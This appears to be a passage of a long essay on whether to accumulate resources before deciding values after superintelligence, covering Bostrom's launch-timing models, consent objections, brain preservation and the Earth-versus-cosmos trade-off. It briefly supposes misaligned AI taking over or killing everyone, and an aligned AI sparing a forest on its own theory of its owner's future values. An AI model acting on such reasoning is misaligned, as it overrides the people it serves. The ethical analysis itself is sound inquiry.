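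The answer changes when few copies are left, because scanning the last one would save the text but not the book. Anthropic often bought books in batches of tens of thousands, and a batch that size could easily include a rare pamphlet without anyone noticing.

A private scan is also a poor replacement for printed copies kept in many places. A company can delete its files in an afternoon or lose them in bankruptcy, but copies of a popular novel are spread across thousands of homes and are unlikely to all be destroyed. Libraries made a related mistake in the twentieth century when they microfilmed old newspapers and threw away the originals. The American writer Nicholson Baker showed in *Double Fold* (2001) that some films had missing or unreadable pages, and that black-and-white film had lost the colour of early comic strips. By then, complete original sets of some newspapers were hard to find.

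Companies that cut books apart to scan them can avoid most of the risk of destroying scarce copies by checking library catalogues first and scanning scarce books intact. Scanning books intact is slower, but Google has done it with millions of library books and returned them to the shelves.

### What it would cost to save more

In 2010, Google estimated that people had published about 130 million different books. At a million characters each, their plain text would fit on a few thousand dollars' worth of hard drives. Scanning them costs far more. At ten cents a page, a price the Internet Archive has charged, a 300-page book costs $30 to scan, and one copy of every book would cost about $4 billion. That is close to the estimated cost of sequencing every named species, and much of the scanning is already done.

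Unpublished papers, photographs and museum objects would cost more, and somebody would have to keep several copies in different places and move them to new equipment every few years. But a growing AI economy could pay for all this without falling noticeably behind a rival. It would have to start early, because fires and server failures could destroy records before their owners decide what to do with them.

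Archivists also have to guess what later people will want to know. The US National Archives keeps only 1 to 3% of the records that the federal government produces. Cheap storage would let it keep far more, but a scan of a document preserves only what the scanner measures. For example, biologists can now use DNA from parchment to identify the animal it came from, but they could not do this from a photograph of the writing.

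Archaeologists used to clean the tartar off ancient teeth to see the teeth. In 2019, Anita Radini and colleagues reported specks of ultramarine, a very expensive blue pigment, in the tartar of a woman buried at a German convent roughly nine hundred years ago. She most likely painted manuscripts and licked her brush. Few historians had thought that a nun in such an obscure place did such work, and nobody recording her skeleton a century earlier would have known to look for pigment in her tartar.

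A superintelligent archivist would be better at guessing what to record and could scan objects in far more detail. It could still miss things, because what is worth recording depends partly on questions people have not yet asked, and under the accumulate-first plan they would put off asking many of them. Keeping the original avoids some of this guesswork. Small things like teeth and pamphlets need only a dry room, but a rock shelter's floor has to stay where it is, so protecting it means giving up the ore underneath.

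## People who die before the outcome is settled

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If people spent fifty years deciding what they value, at least three billion would die before the decision.

People who die before the outcome is settled would get nothing from the accumulate-first plan and have no say in how the survivors used the resources. Some of them, like the last speakers of a language, would also know things that nobody else knew. Archivists could record their opinions, but the plan relies on the views people would reach after long reflection, and these people would die before they could reach them.

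Nearly everyone already knows that they would rather be healthy, so people could tell their AIs to work on cures from the first day, before that reflection is finished. The number of deaths would then depend mainly on how soon AI became good enough to find the cures. Faster growth might therefore save many of the people who would otherwise die waiting, whereas it is likely to make the other losses worse, such as the destruction of forests.

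### A risky operation for a fatal condition

In a working paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if only the interests of those alive today count. This is a *person-affecting view*, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He adopts it to see what follows, and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

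Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison often used by people who warn about AI. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him. Similarly, everyone alive today will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If it is never launched, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half of the world's people are younger than about 30. If it is launched now, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. About 0.07% of them die each year, and someone who stayed at that risk would live about 1,400 more years on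 average (1/0.0007).

If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises the average number of years people have left whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a risk of 50%, for example, the average person could expect 700 years instead of 40, although half of the time everyone would die immediately.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 67%.

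### When waiting is worth it

In practice, people could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom models this option next, weighing the risk that the safety work removes against the deaths during the delay.

In the model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of work cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly balance, and the optimal wait in the model is just eight months.

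If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of work lowers it by 5 percentage points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The best wait in the model is then more than nine years. In both cases, people launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

Very fast progress on safety shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress shortens it because waiting achieves little. Bostrom also tries several ways of valuing extra years of life:

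| How the model values life | Risk of 20%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk of 50%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk of 50%, falling by a hundredth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| As above, and life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| As above, and extra years matter less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

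Discounting future years of life matters most. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years for about 18. The highest acceptable risk therefore drops from 97% to about 44% when the choice is between launching now and never launching. People who expect a much better life after the launch have a reason to hurry, which partly reverses the effect of discounting.

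People in the model can still accept a great deal of risk after a long wait. Under the assumptions in the bottom row, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a hundredth of its value each year, they wait more than four years and then launch with a 48% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects moderate progress until developers have a system capable enough to launch, and then a burst, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, then more slowly. The best pause in these examples is often between a few months and a little over a year. If people could also speed up development before such a system exists, doing so would often be the best choice under the model.

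He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The length of the pause depends heavily on his guesses about the burst of fast progress. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 1.3 years, which is when he assumes the burst ends. If the burst lasted five years, or never came, the advice would change.

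Bostrom says these results do not by themselves support any particular policy. They leave out future generations and treat the launch date as something a single person could set. Real attempts to pause might push development into military projects or less careful countries. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or leave behind a powerful enforcement agency that nobody could control.

### What a delay of one or two years would cost

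In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a delay of a year or two. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths. The same holds if new treatments took another decade to reach everyone, because the delay would push back their arrival by the same amount.

Each percentage point of risk that everyone dies equals about 83 million expected deaths. A one-year delay therefore saves more of the people alive today than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 points, and a two-year delay does so if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.5. If a year of extra work cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save about 83 million lives on average, so the delay would be worthwhile. If it cut the risk only from 2% to 1.8%, it would save about 17 million, and people alive today would do better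 without the delay.

Bostrom's models are less favourable to short delays because they assume that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the real figure. A constant 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but real deaths are concentrated in old age, so most people alive today can wait a year or two at little risk. The first of these delays, which lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, passes the test with the real death rate but fails with Bostrom's, because the risk would then have to fall by more than 2 points.

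People differ widely from the average. If the launch carries a 10% risk, an 85-year-old with a one in ten chance of dying within the year would accept a one-year delay only if it cut that risk by about 9 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old would accept the same delay for a cut of less than a tenth of a point. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner than one that goes by these averages.

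The timing of a delay matters too. Bostrom expects a year of safety work to achieve far more after developers have the finished system than before. He also worries that people who pause too early and see no benefit will be less willing to pause again when it would help.

### Whether eight billion people can share one operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he was appalled that a thinker he admired had written the paper. He objects that it counts only people alive now and reduces their interests mostly to the length and quality of their own lives. He suspects that if you asked people what chance of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would think the question was crazy. His main objection is that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's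 population before they take such a risk.

Häggström also feared that Amodei would read the paper as encouragement to hurry. Amodei's later call for a delay makes that fear less pressing, though other developers could still use the paper that way.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. In his comparison to surgery, the analysis only informs the patient, who still decides whether to have the operation.

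This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent. A heart patient risks only his own life, and other patients can refuse the operation, but a failed launch would kill even people who had refused, along with their children.

Another critic in the discussion pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk *x* can also stand for the share of people who die. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. Yet the critic thinks that anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

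Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone starts with the same chance. The distinction between killing and allowing progress seems weak when developers expect their own system to kill everyone. It is more persuasive at a risk of 1%, since people already accept small risks to others from things like cars and power stations.

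Following the model would also have led to terrible decisions in the past. It implies that a medieval king should have staked all his subjects' lives on an elixir with a 4% chance of making them live to 1,400. Defenders can correctly reply that no such elixir had anything like a 4% chance of working, but this means the model's recommendations are only as good as its users' estimates of small probabilities, which hopeful people are bad at making.

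Some readers think there are possible outcomes worse than death. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude throughout very long lives. Bostrom's models count a launch as either a success or immediate death, so they leave this possibility out.

### If superintelligence does not end ageing

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch ends ageing at once. Even if anti-ageing treatments took ten years to arrive and people died at the model's usual rate until then, the highest acceptable risk in his simple result would fall only from 97% to 96%.

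It would matter much more if few people received the treatments. If only one person in a hundred got them, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the highest acceptable risk would be 25%. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefited, as one commenter imagines, the average would hardly rise, and almost no risk would be worth taking.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, because people could expect to survive it. He gives the example of treatments that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. A delay of fifty years would then cause about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years would now. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such treatments are. He thinks progress against ageing has been slow, although less capable AI systems might speed it up.

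It is also unclear how many people want to live for centuries. Some think a life of seventy or eighty years is complete and further years add little. Bostrom suspects they are thinking of the pain and loneliness of old age, which the treatments would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of their last year for excellent health in the rest of it. This suggests that old people value their remaining time highly, but it is little evidence of whether they would want another thousand years.

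### Future generations and other species

If a launch killed everyone, nobody would be born afterwards. One reader of the paper calculated how long people would wait to launch if they cared moderately about future generations, enough to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. In the simple timing model, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the chance that everyone dies would fall from 19% to about 6%.

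That sacrifice would be very uneven. At the model's death rate, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during the 11 years and lose everything they stood to gain, while the survivors would face a safer launch. The real death rate would give a smaller fraction, but most of those who died would be old.

Bostrom's models also leave out animals and plants. Counting them would give people a reason to agree on limits to industry before the launch, whenever it happens, but would not clearly favour an earlier or a later launch. A hostile AI might destroy most wild species, but so might the fast growth that follows a successful launch.

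### The complaint that delay sacrifices the living

Opponents of delay also raise a serious objection to a well-known argument that Bostrom himself published in 2003. He argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely, because the future could contain so many people. A commenter on his new paper objects that this gives almost no weight to everyone alive today. If each of more than 10²³ possible future people counts as much as a living person, a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify almost any number of present deaths. The commenter would reject any ethics with that result, and points out that the dead would include readers' own parents.

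Some opponents of delay add that the usual argument for it may fail even if future people count. Unlike an asteroid that destroyed all life, AIs that replaced humans might build a civilisation of their own. If those AIs were conscious and their lives went well, someone who cared only about total happiness would need a further reason to prefer humans. Supporters of delay can answer that nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious or happy, and that people may reasonably care about humanity itself.

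However, the case for delay sometimes holds even if only people alive today count. If the risk is 10% and a year of work would remove a tenth of it, they gain from waiting. If the risk is 1%, a year that removed a tenth of it would save about 8 million people on average, while about 62 million would die during the wait. Supporters of that delay would have to appeal to future generations, or to how much living people care about them. So people who agree about ethics may still disagree about a delay, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how quickly it can become safer.

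### Storing the dying

Christiano's extreme fallback of storing people and reviving them later could also help those who die before better medicine arrives. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that preserving dying people's memories might matter more than the invention of writing or printing.

The hope relies on a widely held theory that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between its cells and the strength of those connections. If so, preserving these structures would preserve the memories too, even after the cells had died.

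The older method is *cryonics*. Soon after a person's heart stops, a team cools the body and replaces the blood with chemicals similar to antifreeze. These help the tissue harden like glass as it cools, so fewer ice crystals form and tear the cells. The team then stores the body, or sometimes only the head, in liquid nitrogen at −196°C.

A newer method starts by pumping glutaraldehyde, a fixative, through the blood vessels. This locks the brain's proteins in place before they decay. Technicians then add antifreeze and cool the brain for storage. Researchers tried the method on rabbits and pigs and won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes in 2016 and 2018, after electron microscope images showed that the connections between cells were still traceable. But the fixative kills every cell it reaches. To revive someone, a future civilisation would have to repair the brain almost molecule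 by molecule, or scan it and simulate it on a computer.

Nobody can do either. In 2024, researchers published a map of all the connections in a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths. The median respondent gave a roughly 40% chance that someone could recover memories from a well-preserved brain, and expected the first working simulation of a human brain around 2125. All three researchers work on brain preservation or argue for it, and neuroscientists who found the idea absurd may not have replied. Still, 40% is far higher than one would expect for a procedure few hospitals have considered offering.

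A few organisations sell preservation now. Alcor, in Arizona, has charged $220,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a brain, while the Cryonics Institute in Michigan has charged $28,000. Many customers pay through life insurance. Fewer than a thousand people are in storage worldwide, and many of their brains were damaged before they were preserved, because damage begins within minutes of the heart stopping. Dementia destroys much of what a brain contains long before death.

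Preserving 62 million brains a year at $80,000 each would cost about $5 trillion a year, roughly 4% of the world's output. The price per person would probably be much lower at that scale, and an economy growing as fast as assumed in the accumulate-first plan could easily afford it. If everyone who died had a 40% chance of revival, about 37 million lives would be lost in a year's delay instead of 62 million. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.45 percentage points.

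That is much too optimistic at present, because the 40% applies only to well-preserved brains and almost nobody's brain is preserved. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods are good enough, but he doubts that many people will use them.

Preserved bodies also need continued upkeep. In the 1970s, a cryonics operation in Chatsworth, California, ran out of money and let nine bodies thaw. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* warns that a superintelligent AI might find other uses for the Earth's matter, and an AI that killed everyone would have little reason to keep the freezers running. Preservation can therefore protect people against dying while the launch of superintelligent AI is delayed, but hardly against a launch that goes catastrophically wrong. This gives anyone who expects preservation to work a reason to favor a longer delay.

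### Whether the revived person would be the same one

Clearer Thinking's *Should we try to live forever?* (2025), a podcast interview with Zeleznikow-Johnston, discusses how much brain damage people can suffer before they are no longer the same person. Someone who loses a few weeks of memory after an accident is clearly still the same person. It would be harder to say whether a revived patient was the same person if they had their old temperament but no memory of their family.

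Even a perfect computer simulation of a person might be somebody else. On one view, people survive as long as their memories, character and intentions continue, whether in a brain or a computer. On another, they survive only if the same living brain or body does. Duplicates are a problem for the first view. If a technician ran two simulations of the same woman, each would remember her childhood, but they would be two people, and she was only one. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 27% thought that someone whose mind was uploaded to a computer would survive, and 54% thought that the person would die.

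If the majority is right, a simulation does not give the dead woman the centuries of life she missed. It could still speak for her when people decide how to use the resources, because it would have her memories and values and could go on reflecting as she would have. Voters would have to decide beforehand how many votes she gets if somebody runs a thousand copies of the simulation.

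## Whether the losses defeat the case for accumulating first

All three premises of the accumulate-first plan are false as stated, since wealth cannot buy back everything, growth can destroy some things permanently, and people die while they wait. But people might reasonably accept some losses in return for most of the universe. Deciding whether they should requires comparing a living Earth with a share of everything else.

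### Keeping the share and losing the value

Even if industry destroyed every wild place on Earth, humans could still end up with 99% of all resources and the unaligned AI with 1%. But the destruction would be a loss for humans, who love those places, and not for an AI that wanted only paperclips. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's essay, points out that Taylor's theorem does not cover such cases.

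A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the share of resources that humans end up with, and let *e* be 1 if the Earth survives intact and 0 if it does not. Then

value = *w* × *e* + (1 − *w*) × *r*,

where *w* is the weight that humans give to an intact Earth. The best outcome, an intact Earth and all the resources, has a value of 1.

Suppose *w* is 0.3. If humans keep 99% of the resources but lose the Earth, they get 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69 of the best outcome. They would do equally well with an intact Earth and only 56% of the resources. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 43 percentage points of their share to save the Earth.

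In general, they should give up at most a share *w*/(1 − *w*) of all resources. That is about 11 percentage points if *w* is 0.1, about 1 point if *w* is 0.01, and about a billionth of all resources if *w* is one in a billion.

The table applies the formula to the worst case for sparing land, which is a race on a nearly full Earth with no agreed limits. In this case, humans own 99% of the land and a rival owns 1%.

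| Land that humans leave alone | Their final share | Points of share they give up | Smallest *w* that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0 | – |
| 50% | 98% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 91% | 8 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 50% | 49 | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that leaving this much land alone saves everything people value about the Earth. Sparing half of the land would not save everything, but it could save a great deal, and people would need to care about the Earth only a little for this to be worth one point of share. Sparing 99% of the land makes sense only for people who care about the Earth very much, at least without a treaty.

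The accumulate-first plan appeals to people who do not yet know their *w*, because they can work it out later. But they need at least a rough figure before they tell their AIs how much land to use.

### Letting the AI guess

Aligned AIs might be able to supply that figure. Christiano explained in the discussion under his essay that he usually uses "a person's preferences" to mean what the person would prefer after ideal reflection. An AI that served such preferences might predict that its owner would come to love a forest, and spare the forest without being asked.

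If the AI could predict this perfectly, its owner would not need to wait before choosing. A less certain AI could use a probability-weighted average. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to its owner settling on a *w* of 0.3, and a 90% chance to a *w* close to zero. The average is about 0.03, which justifies giving up about 3 points of share, more than enough to spare half the land in the table.

Averages like this are open to dispute. Someone who cares about the number of future lives may say that far more is at stake if their view is correct, so that view should count for more than its probability suggests. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare stakes across moral views. There is also a practical worry. In the same discussion, Wei Dai complained that Christiano's idea of "short-term preferences" seemed to cover both narrow tasks, such as scheduling an appointment, and broad ones, such as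 gaining influence over the future. An AI that sticks to narrow tasks is easier to trust, but it would clear the forest if that was the job. An AI that spared the forest without being asked would have to act on its own theory of what its owner will come to value.

### Why separate owners would protect too little

Even humans who know their *w* may fail to act on it. According to the comment on Christiano's essay, small groups have less reason than large ones to pay for *public goods*, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. A living Earth is one of these. If one of 99 human groups spares a valley, it bears the whole cost, but all 99 benefit.

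Each group plays independently in Taylor's proof, which makes this problem worse. Playing independently works well for keeping a share, but it does little to protect something that all the groups want and none of them owns. They would also need a common rule about land.

Caring about the Earth also makes people easier to blackmail. Christiano imagines a party with 1% of the resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. If it threatened only the Earth's wild places, anyone whose *w* was above about a third would rather give up 49 percentage points of the resources than lose those places. Humans could not use the same threat against an AI that is indifferent to the Earth. They would have to stop the rival from gaining the means to carry out its threat.

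### How small the Earth is

Given the size of the universe, it may seem unlikely that *w* could be anywhere near 0.3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that people could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. The Sun is therefore one of about 10²¹ reachable stars.

Counting possible people gives an even more extreme result. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites estimates that computers powered by the stars could run at least 10⁵⁸ simulated people in the universe. If 10 billion people lived on Earth in each century for another billion years, the total would be only 10¹⁷.

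On the *total view* in ethics, an outcome is better if it contains more total value. If every happy life adds the same amount of value, the Earth's weight in that total is about 10⁻⁴¹, and people should not give up any noticeable share of the cosmos for the Earth. Torres describes this view but does not share it.

The argument from scale is decisive only for people who think value grows in proportion to resources. Many would say that a billion flourishing galaxies are better than one, but not a billion times better. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in resources, starting from one star, adds the same amount of value. Reaching 10²¹ stars takes 21 such increases. Getting 50% of those stars rather than 99% loses about 0.3 of one increase, or 1.4% of the total value. Someone who gave the Earth a weight of only 0.02 would then accept that loss to save it.

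Even people who do value resources in proportion to their amount could accept a joint delay. Toby Ord has estimated that the part of the universe people could reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, as distant galaxies move away. If every party waited together, nobody would lose any share to a rival, and each year's wait would lose only that fraction. If only the reachable galaxies were at stake, someone with a *w* of one in a billion should therefore be willing to wait five years to save the Earth, while someone with a *w* of 10⁻⁴¹ should not wait at all.

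The energy needed to expand into space also weakens the case for covering the Earth with factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light, one for each reachable galaxy. But that is about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a thousand years. A party that wants distant galaxies therefore needs a large industry in space. Paving the last forests would add very little to that industry, so the forests are in danger mainly before it exists.

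*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that it would make sense to focus only on disasters on the scale of human extinction, as some people who take a long view do, if likely futures divided sharply into extremely good ones and the rest. A future in which people own 99% of the cosmos but have lost the Earth doesn't fit this division. At a *w* of 0.3, it is worth far more than extinction and far less than what they could have had.

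### Whether people want a living Earth in the long term

Christiano answers worries about people's other preferences by counting only their long-term ones. If an AI invests everything while humans invest a tenth of what they have, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. In his view, this would be because the humans cared less about the future. He adds that a majority might recover some of the lost influence, for example by taxing those who save. Humans who spared their land could similarly tax those who built on theirs.

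Dai called the reply "too glib", arguing that if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, they will have lost much of what they really wanted. His objection can count against conservation, because people who use their influence to protect forests may later wish they had kept it for the galaxies, but they may also wish they had done more for the forests.

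Christiano's reply works for a wish to walk in the woods next spring, but not for a wish that tigers will still exist in a hundred thousand years, which is as much about the distant future as a wish for paperclips. Unlike saving money, saving tigers produces only tigers. A plan that counts only resources people can convert into anything will therefore leave tigers out, even though the people who want them are thinking about the long term.

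A defender could say that even this is not long enough. At the natural extinction rates that biologists use, a species lasts between half a million and ten million years on average, while the stars will shine for far longer, so tigers would be gone for most of the future whatever people did. But some species would leave descendants, and a million years is a long time by any ordinary standard. People may also want the future to have a certain history, such as one in which their descendants did not wipe out the tigers. That wish can still be satisfied or frustrated after the tigers would have died out anyway.

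### People who never knew what they lost

Two centuries after the last forest falls, people may not miss it, which raises the question of whether its absence is still a loss. Torres discusses a similar question about human extinction. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. The absence of humans afterwards is not bad, on these views, because nobody is left to be harmed by it. On *further-loss views*, the absence is also bad, because it rules out things of value that could have existed.

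Someone who extends the equivalence view to species can say that the extinction of tigers is bad for the tigers that die and for the people who grieve, but that a world without tigers is no worse for later people who are content with it. This position is consistent, and under it the harm to every animal that dies when machines clear its habitat, and to every person who watches it happen, still counts.

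The view that later contentment excuses a loss gives only limited support to the plan to accumulate first. If that view were right, an AI could succeed at the plan by destroying whatever was expensive to keep and raising children who had never heard of it. People who adopted the plan to get what they wanted would have no protection against the AI reducing their wants to match what was left.

Some changes of mind do deserve respect. It seems to Christiano that he is more right than earlier generations were, so he thinks later ones may be more right than he is. If people came to care less about forests because they had understood something, there would be no reason to overrule them. But we would need some sign that they had learned something, and never having seen a forest isn't one.

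Longer lives would also affect the case for accumulating first. If medicine ended ageing early in the period of accumulation, many of the people making the choice two centuries later would remember the forest and know what they had lost.

### What people would need for reflection

Species, cultures, records and people may also help later decision-makers choose, sometimes quite directly. For example, someone trying to decide what is worth wanting might have found the lost parts of the Herculaneum scroll on ethics useful.

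Living cultures show that people can live for generations with little property, or treat a river as a relative, and what such lives are like. Their members can answer questions that ethnographers never recorded. When one of them dies while society is still accumulating wealth, others lose the chance to hear a view that might have changed their minds.

These losses could also bias the result. Suppose people spend two centuries deciding how much a wild Earth matters, while their AIs replace it with factories. By the end, they can see what the factories make, but they know the forests only from films and old books. They are likely to choose a lower *w* than people who could see both, and to believe they chose it through careful thought.

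This argument has limits. A beetle that nobody has noticed is unlikely to change anyone's moral philosophy, and philosophers have done good work while living in cities. People deciding with superintelligent help would also still have plenty to reflect on. They need a good range of examples, such as some forests of each kind and some communities with very different ways of life. The need for reflection therefore gives people a strong reason to save some examples of each kind of thing, but only a weak reason to save them all. To justify saving more, they would have to appeal to what they value about the things themselves.

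### Keeping the Earth and transforming the rest

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, try to avoid choosing between the Earth and the cosmos. They propose that humans preserve the Earth and some space around it for existing life, and rearrange the rest of the reachable universe to make it as valuable as possible. That might mean turning a lifeless planet into a giant mind that thinks and enjoys itself. Baum, in *Publications*, lists a 2026 version in *Futures* under his name alone.

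Baum and Owe start by asking whether people should replace humanity with something better in every morally relevant way, if they could and everyone would die as a result. They call this question difficult. Some people think one should always choose the better outcome, while others think existing people and other living things are worth keeping even if something better could replace them. Baum and Owe reject the idea that humans deserve protection just for being human, and ask the same question about all life on Earth.

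Their main argument is that the two sides can compromise and both get nearly everything they want. The compromise could set aside the solar system, or even the Milky Way, and still leave almost all of the reachable universe for transformation. People who want to keep the Earth would also lose little, since life on Earth has so far only observed what lies beyond the solar system, apart from sending out five space probes.

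Such a compromise might also prevent a war, because people who feared that advanced AI would replace them would have less reason to fight those who wanted to build it. Baum and Owe admit that most of the affected beings, including animals, future people and minds that do not exist yet, could have no say.

They also argue from uncertainty that preserving the Earth is a form of insurance. If people told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled the rest of the cosmos with smiley faces, something of value would remain on Earth. They note that this works only if the AI leaves the Earth alone, so the insurance covers a mistake about what to build elsewhere but not a complete loss of control. The compromise also insures people against being wrong about ethics, since it gives some weight to both views.

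The most serious objection is that a transformed Earth might be better. Most people would be glad to see a desert turned into a forest, and the same reasoning could support turning a forest into something more valuable. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this argument and concede that they cannot definitively reject it. Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep the Earth anyway, but only to people who accept it. The compromise may be easier to defend as a way to live with the disagreement than as the right answer to it.

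Other critics would also preserve dead planets, out of respect for undisturbed natural processes. Baum and Owe doubt that this value is large enough to justify this, and think it would clearly be good to turn lifeless planets into Earth-like places. But they suggest setting aside other parts of space that turn out to be special, especially if anything lives there.

The proposal fits the accumulate-first plan well. People would only have to decide now whether to keep the Earth, and could decide later how to use all the other stars. Under the formula, someone with a *w* of 0.3 would get almost the best possible outcome, and someone who cared only about the number of stars would lose about one part in 10²¹ if the boundary enclosed just the solar system.

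But Baum and Owe's proposal to preserve the Earth assumes a technology that can already rearrange the cosmos. The greatest danger to forests comes earlier, while industry is still growing on Earth. If preservation began only in 2070, some forests might have become strip mines by then. The proposal also leaves open what people may do on the preserved Earth, and people have already driven species extinct without superintelligence.

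### What can wait for better advice

Baum and Owe mention the option of postponing the whole question but do not evaluate it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a general argument for postponement. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can now. On this argument, people should therefore work only on alignment.

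They accept this for some problems. If AI will soon be far better at discovering drugs, searching for them by hand today brings little lasting benefit. But they think people should act early when a problem will arise before AI can help, or when the chance to deal with it will disappear first. Treaties and institutions can take years to set up, and superintelligence may not make this much faster, because people still have to meet, argue and vote.

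By their test, people can often postpone studying something irreplaceable but not saving it. Later AIs can read a sealed scroll, work out which genes mattered in an extinct frog, or decide what to do with a distant galaxy, but they cannot interview a speaker who died in 2035 or take cells from a species that nobody sampled. Somebody has to collect the scroll, the recordings and the cells first, even if nobody yet knows how to use them.

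Agreements to protect places also become harder to reach over time, because rivals can bargain more easily before they know who will win. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future to a 20% chance of all of it. Similarly, landowners may all agree to protect a region while nobody knows where the most useful ore lies, but the one who finds it will want an exception.

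MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries with environmental protections could fall behind countries without them, and might then lower their standards to keep up. They also suggest an agreement that nobody send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, at least without wide approval. This could ease the pressure to lower standards, because falling slightly behind on Earth would matter much less if no one could claim other star systems early.

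The agreement would need inspectors, because star systems seem easier to defend than to attack, so a rival who broke the rule might keep what it took. For the same reason, waiting is not automatically the safe choice, since a galaxy that somebody else takes may be lost as permanently as a forest that machines clear.

### Four ways to amend the plan

People who like the accumulate-first plan but want to avoid its worst losses can change it in several ways:

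| Amendment | What it protects best | What it protects in part | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate under fixed limits | Listed habitats and sites, and the climate if the limits cover heat | Species that also live outside the listed places | Fading languages, dying people, and places nobody thought to list |
| Record before destroying | Texts, images and DNA sequences | Languages, species with frozen cells, and perhaps the minds of people whose brains are preserved | Originals, living communities, and whatever the recorders miss |
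| Preserve a region outright | Whole ecosystems and buried sites, including what nobody has studied | Cultures whose members choose to stay there | Everything that exists only elsewhere, and people who die |
| Slow down | Nothing completely | Whatever fast industry would have destroyed | Losses that are already under way |

Fixed limits cost little if everyone accepts them. Unlike a reserve, they can also cover dangers that cross borders, such as heat. But someone has to write them before people know what is there, which was the problem at Juukan Gorge.

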